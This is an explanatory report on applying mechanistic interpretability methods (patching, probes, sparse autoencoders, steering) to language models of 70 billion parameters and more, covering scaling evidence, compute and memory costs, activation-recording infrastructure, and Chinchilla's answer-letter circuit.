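# Interpretability Studies Run Directly on Language Models of 70 Billion Parameters and More

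## What the small-model findings claim and how a large model can test them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers its behaviour depends on. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure the trained network follows, and in most cases they do not know what it is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by measuring and altering the network's activations, the values it computes while processing a text. The field is still some way from most of its scientific and practical goals, according to a review of its methods, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

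Most detailed results in interpretability come from small models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) started with networks of at most two layers and left out part of the usual architecture. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one behaviour through GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 600 times larger and may not work the same way. The related-work survey in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) lists generalisation across scale and model families as a central challenge for interpretability. Researchers who can read and alter a large model's activations can test directly whether the small-model findings hold in that model.

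### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it, and Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, the update at one token position is

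hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, mₗ the output of that layer's MLP and aₗⱼ the output of its j-th attention head.

After the last layer, a matrix W_U converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, use this form for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model:

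logits = W_U · (1/RMS) · Σₗ (mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ)

The model divides the final vector by its root mean square (RMS) to keep the vector's scale steady. If one treats RMS as a constant, a single matrix multiplication gives each component's contribution to any token's score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this direct logit attribution. It is an approximation, and Lieberum and colleagues warn that it may fail when one zeroes components in the last few layers, because those layers contribute most of the RMS.

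An attention head works with four matrices. From the residual stream x at the current position it computes a query, q = xW_Q. From the stream at the current position and every earlier one it computes a key, k = xW_K, and a value, v = xW_V. The head compares the query with each key and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

weights = softmax(qKᵀ / √d)

Here K is the matrix of keys and d is the dimension of each key. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the last word whose query matches the key at "Mary" will copy information from that position, and the copied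 vector can raise the logit of "Mary" as the next word.

### Four tools for reading and changing activations

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one MLP's output with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and the logit of "Rome" falls, that MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every component shows which components carry this information. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch doesn't change what they share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location.

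Let Y be some measure of the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and let A(x) be the output of component A on prompt x. The total effect of patching in A from another prompt x′ is

total effect = Y(x, with A(x′) in place of A(x)) − Y(x)

The model recomputes everything downstream of the patch, so this figure includes A's effects through later heads and MLPs. The direct effect excludes these. To measure A's direct effect on a later component B, the researcher subtracts A(x) from B's input and adds A(x′), keeping B's other inputs unchanged. For the logits, with RMS fixed, the direct effect is W_U · (A(x′) − A(x)) / RMS. A head in the middle of the network may have almost no direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because it changes where a later head attends.

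Researchers can also copy activations in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. The two directions can give different results. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, denoising A restores the behaviour and noising A leaves it intact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that, in general, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus a term for the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it.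 With the behaviour scored as 1 or 0, that term is +1 when both components are needed and −1 when either is enough.

GPT-2 small provides an example of the case in which either component suffices. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A component can therefore look unimportant under patching just because it has a backup.

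The second tool, the linear probe, only reads activations. It is a classifier that estimates the probability of a property from an activation vector h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. A researcher might record the activations at the last token of many true and many false statements and fit a probe to separate the two. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. A successful probe shows that the property correlates with the activations in a way a linear classifier can detect, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Position* that correlational evidence does not support claims about what an intervention would do.

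Probes can also rely on surface features of their training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests on Gemma-3-27b-it, a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 100% on data like its training set but 16.5% and 21.7% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. Accuracy on data that differ from the training set is therefore the figure to look for with any probe on a large model.

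With a probe the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from z:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z stands for one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction in activation space. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

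‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises the summed size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of nonzero entries per token. An SAE with an L0 of 50 rebuilds each vector from an average of 50 features, out of a dictionary that may hold tens of thousands. A low L0 makes a reconstruction easier to read but usually less accurate. The dictionary has more entries than the activation vector because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that is active almost only on apostrophes.

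Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the direction and the number α sets the strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), v is the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. *Steering Awareness* (2025) instead takes the activations for "Tell me about" followed by a concept and subtracts the mean for 152 neutral words. The weights of a probe or the decoder column of an SAE feature can also serve as v, which tests the probe or feature. If adding the direction changes the output as expected from the label, the evidence goes beyond correlation. Often the output does not change as expected. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which steering along the direction of a highly accurate probe did not reliably change behaviour.

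### Four findings from small models

The best-known result concerns indirect-object identification, which here means completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the output of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the logits of the two names. The explanation is incomplete, because a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The two effects differed by up to 87% of the original gap. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the researchers again found a few heads with a strong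 direct effect, but some of these attended to neither name. The claim to test in a large model is that a behaviour depends on a few heads with distinct jobs.

Another finding is that models track the order of items in a list with a simple numerical code. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models tie an entity to its attribute with vectors from a continuous subspace. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, then located a direction in Llama2-7B along which an item's place in the list increases. Given a text in which the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, the model correctly answers that Box Z contains the coffee. When the researchers shifted the activation for Box Z one step along the direction, the answer changed to the stone, and a larger shift changed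 it to the map. The steps are not perfectly even, and some shifts skip an item or repeat one. The same kind of code appeared in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so this is the best replicated of the four findings across model families, although the models tested are all close in size.

The broader linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space and that a concept's strength corresponds to the distance along its direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) examines a direction for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 small and in Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, from a strong version, that all are. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version, but other work has shown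 that the strong version is false for some models. Studies of large models can add to the list of linear concepts, including more abstract ones, such as deception, that a 117-million-parameter model may hardly represent.

The last finding is that SAE features tend to be interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters, had a language model describe each feature, and scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on new text. SAE features scored higher than single neurons and directions from older statistical methods, although the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. Features also had sensible effects on the model's output. For example, removing the apostrophe feature mainly lowered the logit of "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

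### How far up the evidence reaches

The most systematic attempt to follow circuits across model sizes is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The team searched for circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, each with 154 saved checkpoints. The four tasks were indirect-object identification, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and making a verb agree with its subject. For every connection in a model, the team estimated how much corrupting it would change the output, then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

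The results favour continuity. The heads that copy the correct name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training at every model size. Individual heads later stopped performing their functions and others took over, but the overall procedure stayed the same. From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the steps of the procedure from GPT-2 small mostly accounted for more than half of the effect that the team measured at each stage, and for the final heads the figure was above 70%. But the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate-detecting heads found in the larger ones. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of components of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

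This is good evidence for the range it covers. But the largest model in the circuit search has 2.8 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of 70 billion. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of models up to 12 billion parameters but left the two largest out of the search because it would have taken too much compute. All the models belong to one family. The tasks had to be easy enough for the small models, so nearly every model ended up equally good at them, and there was little reason for a larger model to solve them differently. Tigges and colleagues think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, would show other trends. Later work has not used much larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

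Studying only one model family may matter as much as studying only small models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 at up to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5, like many of the largest models, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh had to disable two to five heads in Pythia, but only one in Qwen2.5, to destroy 80% of the performance on indirect-object identification. The same loss on a task of continuing repeated sequences required disabling 22 and 28 heads in the two larger Pythia models, and two to six in the Qwen2.5 models.

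Venkatesh concludes that the design of the attention heads matters more than size and that large models may be easier to study than most people assume. The evidence for this is thin, because the two families also differ in training data and recipe, as the paper acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head is also in the first layer for both name-tracking and factual recall, which would also be the case if that layer did something every task depends on. Still, the comparison shows that a difference between Pythia and a 70-billion-parameter model from another family is not necessarily an effect of scale.

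### Three senses in which a finding can carry over

The question "Does it scale?" has more than one answer. For example, Lieberum and colleagues could apply the standard tools to Chinchilla without trouble, but their explanation of the most important heads covered only part of what those heads did. A large-model study might show any of three distinct things.

The weakest claim is that the method still works on a large model. Patching singles out a limited set of components, a probe works on data it has not seen, and an SAE trains to a tolerable reconstruction loss. These results show that the tool works, but not that the large model works like the small one, since patching could just as well single out heads that do something new.

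A finding carries over in a stronger sense if the same kind of mechanism appears in the large model. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so they can't be matched across models by number. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which mechanisms can correspond: what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they arise, how they connect to other components, and what region of the weight or activation space they occupy. Trott tested some of these on heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes with nine training runs each. In all of them the heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position varied considerably, even between runs of the same model. A large model can therefore have the mechanism in a different place, so the comparison has to rest mainly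 on what the components do and how they connect.

The most demanding sense is that the mechanism explains as much of the behaviour as it did in the small model. Testing this requires comparable figures for both models, such as the 87% for the circuit in GPT-2 small. The study of Pythia circuits can't be used for this comparison because its search only accepted circuits that reached 80%. The number of components needed to reach that threshold rose with model size. For SAEs, the usual measure is how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Sharkey and colleagues report one such test on GPT-4, a frontier model in its time. With an SAE of 16 million features in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

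## The models studied, their distance from the frontier, and the cost of recording them

Researchers have published detailed studies of the internals of at least six language models with 70 billion parameters or more. Google DeepMind trained the earliest, Chinchilla, and never released it. The other five are open-weight models. Two are from Meta (Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B), and three are from Chinese companies (Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking). None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026.

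### Parameters and training compute

Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are mixture-of-experts models. Nearly every layer has many smaller networks, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, the base for Kimi K2 Thinking, has 1 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). The router in each mixture-of-experts layer picks 8 of 384 experts, according to a summary page by Kimi.

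Training compute is another measure of size. It counts the additions and multiplications that went into training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model does about 2 operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. The total for Llama 3.1 405B is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for Kimi K2 it is 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 3.0 × 10²⁴. The table applies this rule to all six models, using the developers' published layer and token counts. B stands for billion and T for trillion.

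| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 (announced only) | 70B | 70B | 80 | 1.4T | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405B | 405B | 126 | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 70B | 70B | 80 | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, base of DeepSeek-R1 | December 2024 | 671B | 37B | 61 | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
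| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235B | 22B | 94 | 36T | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2, base of Kimi K2 Thinking | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | 61 | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, gives nearly the same compute for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, and a figure about 10% higher for Llama 3.3 70B.

The models rank very differently by compute than by total parameters. Kimi K2 has the most parameters of the six but comes fifth in compute. Llama 3.3 70B, which ties with Chinchilla for the fewest parameters, comes second. Llama 3.1 405B took about 13 times as much compute as Kimi K2, with less than half the parameters. The order near the bottom is uncertain, because Epoch AI puts Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above its figure of 3.5 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1. But Llama 3.3 70B is ahead of all three mixture-of-experts models on either set of figures.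 A result from a trillion-parameter model is therefore not automatically stronger evidence about scale than a result from a 70-billion-parameter one.

Chinchilla and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and layers, but Llama was trained on almost eleven times as much text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Google DeepMind had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Llama 3.3 70B was trained on more than 200, and Qwen3-235B on more than 1,600 per active parameter. The ratio in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a mechanism is found in Chinchilla but not in Llama 3.3 70B, the number of parameters cannot explain the difference, but the amount of training might.

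### Distance from the frontier

Developers of the strongest closed models seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels speculative. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and nearly 170 times that of Kimi K2.

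backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including later training stages. Some may have taken more, and in a reply Vladimir Nesov uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. Llama 3.1 405B is within a factor of three of 10²⁶ FLOP, so its training compute is not far from that of many current models.

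The open models studied are a long way behind the frontier in capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Llama 3.3 70B scores 128, Llama 3.1 405B 129, DeepSeek-V3 133, DeepSeek-R1 and the first version of Qwen3-235B 140, and Kimi K2 Thinking 146. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two Llama models have the lowest scores of the open models, although they used the most training compute. Newer models gain more capability from each training operation, and much of the improvement comes from training that the rule of thumb for estimating compute leaves out.

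The gap between open and closed models is usually given as a length of time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind GPT-4o at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days.

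Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, for the first months of 2026. For cyber capabilities, it found a lag of six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The larger figure may be more accurate because developers cannot train on private test questions. All these estimates compare released models, and Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

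These figures describe the best open model at the time, but interpretability researchers mostly work on older ones. OpenAI's o3 reached the level of Kimi K2 Thinking on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, so by December 2026 that level was almost 20 months old. The two Llama models' level dates from spring 2024. The scores have error margins of several points, so the dates are rough, but the lag is well over a year, much longer than the usual figure of three or four months.

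Studies of the newest open models would reduce the distance from the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. About 104 billion of those parameters are active per token, more than three times as many as in Kimi K2, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. By early December 2026, researchers outside Moonshot had had the model's weights for only a month.

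### Differences besides size

The mixture-of-experts design leaves the residual stream as it was, so direct logit attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all apply. What changes is each layer's MLP output, which now depends on the router:

mₗ = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

The sum runs over the experts that the router picks for this token, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i for its input vector h, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. Routing complicates patching because a patch in an early layer can change which experts run in later layers. The measured effect then reflects both the new information and the switch to different experts, which cannot happen in a model with ordinary MLPs.

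The models also differ in their attention designs. The two Llama models and Qwen3-235B use grouped-query attention, in which Venkatesh found that disabling a single head could destroy a behaviour. In DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector. Chinchilla uses ordinary attention, like GPT-2 and Pythia.

Unlike current models, GPT-2 and Pythia were trained only to predict text. Current models go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. It can add a lot of capability for little compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took only about 6% more compute than DeepSeek-V3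 and scores 7 points higher. R1 started from V3 and has the same architecture, so comparing their internals is one of the few ways to see what reinforcement learning changes at this scale.

DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode write a reasoning trace, which can run to thousands of tokens, before they answer. Circuit analysis in small models explains how a model predicts one token from a fixed text, but in a reasoning model, much of the computation depends on tokens the model has already written. If a researcher patches an activation early in the trace, the model may write a different next token. From there on, the patched and unpatched runs contain different texts, and their positions no longer correspond. Researchers can avoid this by holding the text of the trace fixed, but then they miss any effect that works by changing what the model writes.

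### Fitting a model into memory

To run a model, a researcher has to load all its parameters into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). At 16 bits, a common precision, each parameter takes two bytes. A typical research server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each:

memory available: 8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits: 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits: 405 billion × 1 byte = 405 GB

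At 16 bits the model does not fit on one server, so the researcher needs a second server and software that splits the model between the two. At 8 bits it fits on one, with 235 GB left for activations. Llama 3.3 70B needs only 140 GB at 16 bits, which two GPUs can hold. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), labs with such hardware can study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but studying anything larger is far more technically complex.

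A mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic but not memory, because any expert may have to process the next token. DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 GB even at 8 bits, slightly more than the server has. Kimi K2 would take 2,000 GB at 16 bits and at least 500 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 6,000 GB at 16 bits, which would require ten servers.

Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantization. In a simple version, the software divides the parameters into blocks, chooses a step size s for each block, and rounds every parameter w to a whole number of steps:

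ŵ = s · round(w / s)

With 8 bits, the number of steps can range from −127 to 127, and with 4 bits, from −7 to 7. If the largest parameter in a block is 0.127, the 8-bit step is 0.001, and a parameter of 0.0234 rounds to 0.023, an error of less than 2%. The 4-bit step is about 0.018, so the same parameter rounds to 0.018, an error of more than 20%. One unusually large parameter makes the step larger for its whole block, so practical methods treat such outliers separately.

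The rounded model usually writes almost the same text as the original, but its activations differ slightly in every layer, and this could change an interpretability result. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on activations at one precision may perform worse at another. Rounding error can hide components with small effects. In a mixture-of-experts model, when two experts score almost equally, a small change can make the router pick the other one. Patching is somewhat less affected because it compares two runs through the same rounded parameters, so part of the error cancels out, but the result still describes the rounded model. Repeating a sample of the measurements at both precisions is a safeguard that takes little compute.

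Rounding a model's numbers to lower precision is mainly a concern for models trained at higher precision than they are run at, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained at 16 bits and many users run at 8. Moonshot did the last part of Kimi K2 Thinking's training at 4-bit precision, so the released model already includes the rounding. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in V3's training at 8 bits.

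Even when a model fits in memory, experiments on it can take a lot of compute. Patching each layer at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 12 × 100 = 1,200 runs in GPT-2 small and 126 × 100 = 12,600 in Llama 3.1 405B. Each Llama run also uses about 3,500 times as many parameters, so the full experiment takes around 36,000 times as much arithmetic. One team studying how Llama models track the beliefs of characters in a story skipped some of its tests on the 405-billion-parameter model for lack of compute.

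### Recording Kimi K2 Thinking

Training a sparse autoencoder requires few interventions but a very large number of recorded activations. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of the English Wikipedia. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, according to Goodfire, but a model of this size represents more concepts and finer distinctions. At 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for simple research code, recording 3 billion tokens would take 347 days.

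Goodfire therefore started from SGLang, an open-source inference server. Such a program runs a model for many users at once and keeps the GPUs as busy as possible. It is fast because it splits and recombines texts, but this makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. Goodfire changed SGLang as little as it could and built the following procedure around it.

Goodfire's engineers prepared the texts in advance, including answers the model had already generated, so the model didn't have to generate anything during recording. Processing existing text is much faster than generating new text, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel but has to generate them one by one. This preparation also let Goodfire do without CUDA graphs, a technique that mainly speeds up generation and interferes with recording.

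The server divides the model's weights among eight GPUs, so in the middle of a layer each GPU holds only part of the result. At certain points the GPUs synchronise and add up their parts. Goodfire captured activations from the residual stream right after one of these points, once the layer had added its MLP output. The vector is complete there, so no extra code is needed to assemble it.

The vectors then had to leave the GPU without delaying the model. The modified server copies each batch into a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and queues a short message that identifies the copy's location and source texts. A separate process reads the message, waits until the copy is complete and moves the data to the server's main memory. Another process compresses the data and writes it to disk. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long row and splits long texts into chunks, so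 before writing, this process separates the texts again, works out each token's original position and labels every vector with its source.

A server with eight GPUs recorded 14,000 tokens a second in this way. Goodfire says that ten servers finish the job in six hours, and the figure is right:

3,000,000,000 ÷ (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds ≈ 5.95 hours

A single server would need two and a half days. Goodfire also says a simpler approach on the same ten servers would take about a week. That implies around 500 tokens a second per server, so the engineering made recording nearly 30 times faster.

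The recording of Kimi K2 takes up about 33 terabytes after compression, which is consistent with the model's dimensions. Each residual-stream vector has 7,168 entries, so 3 billion vectors at two bytes per entry take up 43 terabytes before compression. Recording all 61 layers would take about 2,000 terabytes even with compression. Teams recording a model of this size therefore have to choose layers in advance, while a team working on GPT-2 small can save every layer and choose later. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the recording and used its features to steer the model's reasoning.

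### A shared copy for outside researchers

Few academic groups can study models of this size. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers from the *Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and noted the largest open-weight model in each. They compared the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40%. Because much better open models were available for part of that time, they attribute this to engineering and infrastructure problems as well as a lack of suitable models. The survey is from 2024, so the proportion may have changed. It also does not distinguish researchers who lacked the hardware from those who chose a small model because its circuits are easier to trace or because earlier work had used it.

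To make larger models accessible, the same paper presents NNsight, a library for writing experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs them on models it keeps loaded. The researcher writes ordinary code that refers to parts of the model, and NNsight turns it into an intervention graph to run later. The graph is a list of operations that specifies which activations to read, what to compute from them and where to write the result. These operations must follow the order of the model's computation, so an experiment cannot use a late layer's activation to change an earlier layer in the same run. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which runs it alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

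In the paper's example, the researcher sets three neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, and the model then continues the prompt "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The instruction takes three lines, and one setting determines whether it runs on the researcher's own machine or on NDIF. For Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF divides the model among many GPUs and sends each one the whole graph, so the researcher does not have to manage the division.

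NDIF lets many researchers use one loaded copy of a model at the same time, because each intervention applies only to the run that requested it and leaves the stored parameters unchanged. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets researchers run any code inside the model, so each of them needs a separate copy. Petals, an earlier public system, spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but it has to send activations to the researcher and back for every intervention. NDIF can do the patching and compute the change in the logits on its own servers, and it was much faster than Petals at this in the paper's tests.

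Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with a dedicated machine, running models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters on 32 prompts from the indirect-object task. On the dedicated machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF required no loading, but sending the request added a roughly constant delay. Patching was faster through NDIF for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

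NDIF can only host models whose weights it has. Companies could run the same software on their closed models without releasing the weights, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage them to do so.

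## How Chinchilla 70B picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then give the letter next to it. Lieberum and colleagues studied the second step in Chinchilla 70B and left the first, which depends on factual knowledge, for later work.

The researchers wanted a task that small models could not do but that still had a clear procedure, because circuit analysis had worked best on tasks with one. Within the Chinchilla family, giving the letter of the correct answer met both conditions. The table shows how three model sizes did on MMLU with five solved examples in each prompt, scored by the letter of the answer and by its text.

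| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7B model scores barely above that by letter and seven points above it by text, which suggests that it has some of the knowledge but cannot use it to choose the letter. Seven points is weak evidence, but the team also wrote questions that require no knowledge. One asks which option corresponds to "concent" and lists "concent" among four word fragments. Only the 70B model did better than chance on these questions. The smaller models' loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct letter, was log 4 (about 1.39), which is the loss of a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 25%. The smaller models had learned to answer with one of the four letters, but not how to choose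 among them.

For the circuit analysis, the team gave Chinchilla questions from six MMLU topics on which it does well, without including solved examples in the prompts. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token should be a bare letter. With other endings, the model spread its probability over several almost identical tokens for the same letter.

### Forty-five components out of 5,200

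Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, so 80 × 65 = 5,200 components contribute to the residual stream at the last token. For each one, the team computed the direct effect on the logits of the four letters and subtracted the average over the four:

Δ = W_ABCD · f / RMS

net effect = Δ_correct − (Δ_A + Δ_B + Δ_C + Δ_D) / 4

Here f is the component's output at the last token, and W_ABCD is the part of W_U that belongs to the four letters. If C is right and a head adds 3 to the logit of C and 1 to each of the others, its net effect is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. An MLP that adds 3 to all four letters has a net effect of zero. The measure therefore leaves out components that make the model answer with a letter in the first place. The team found several such components but did not pursue them.

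Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had fairly large effects and many had small ones. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. This sum excludes some other components that consistently worked against the right letter.

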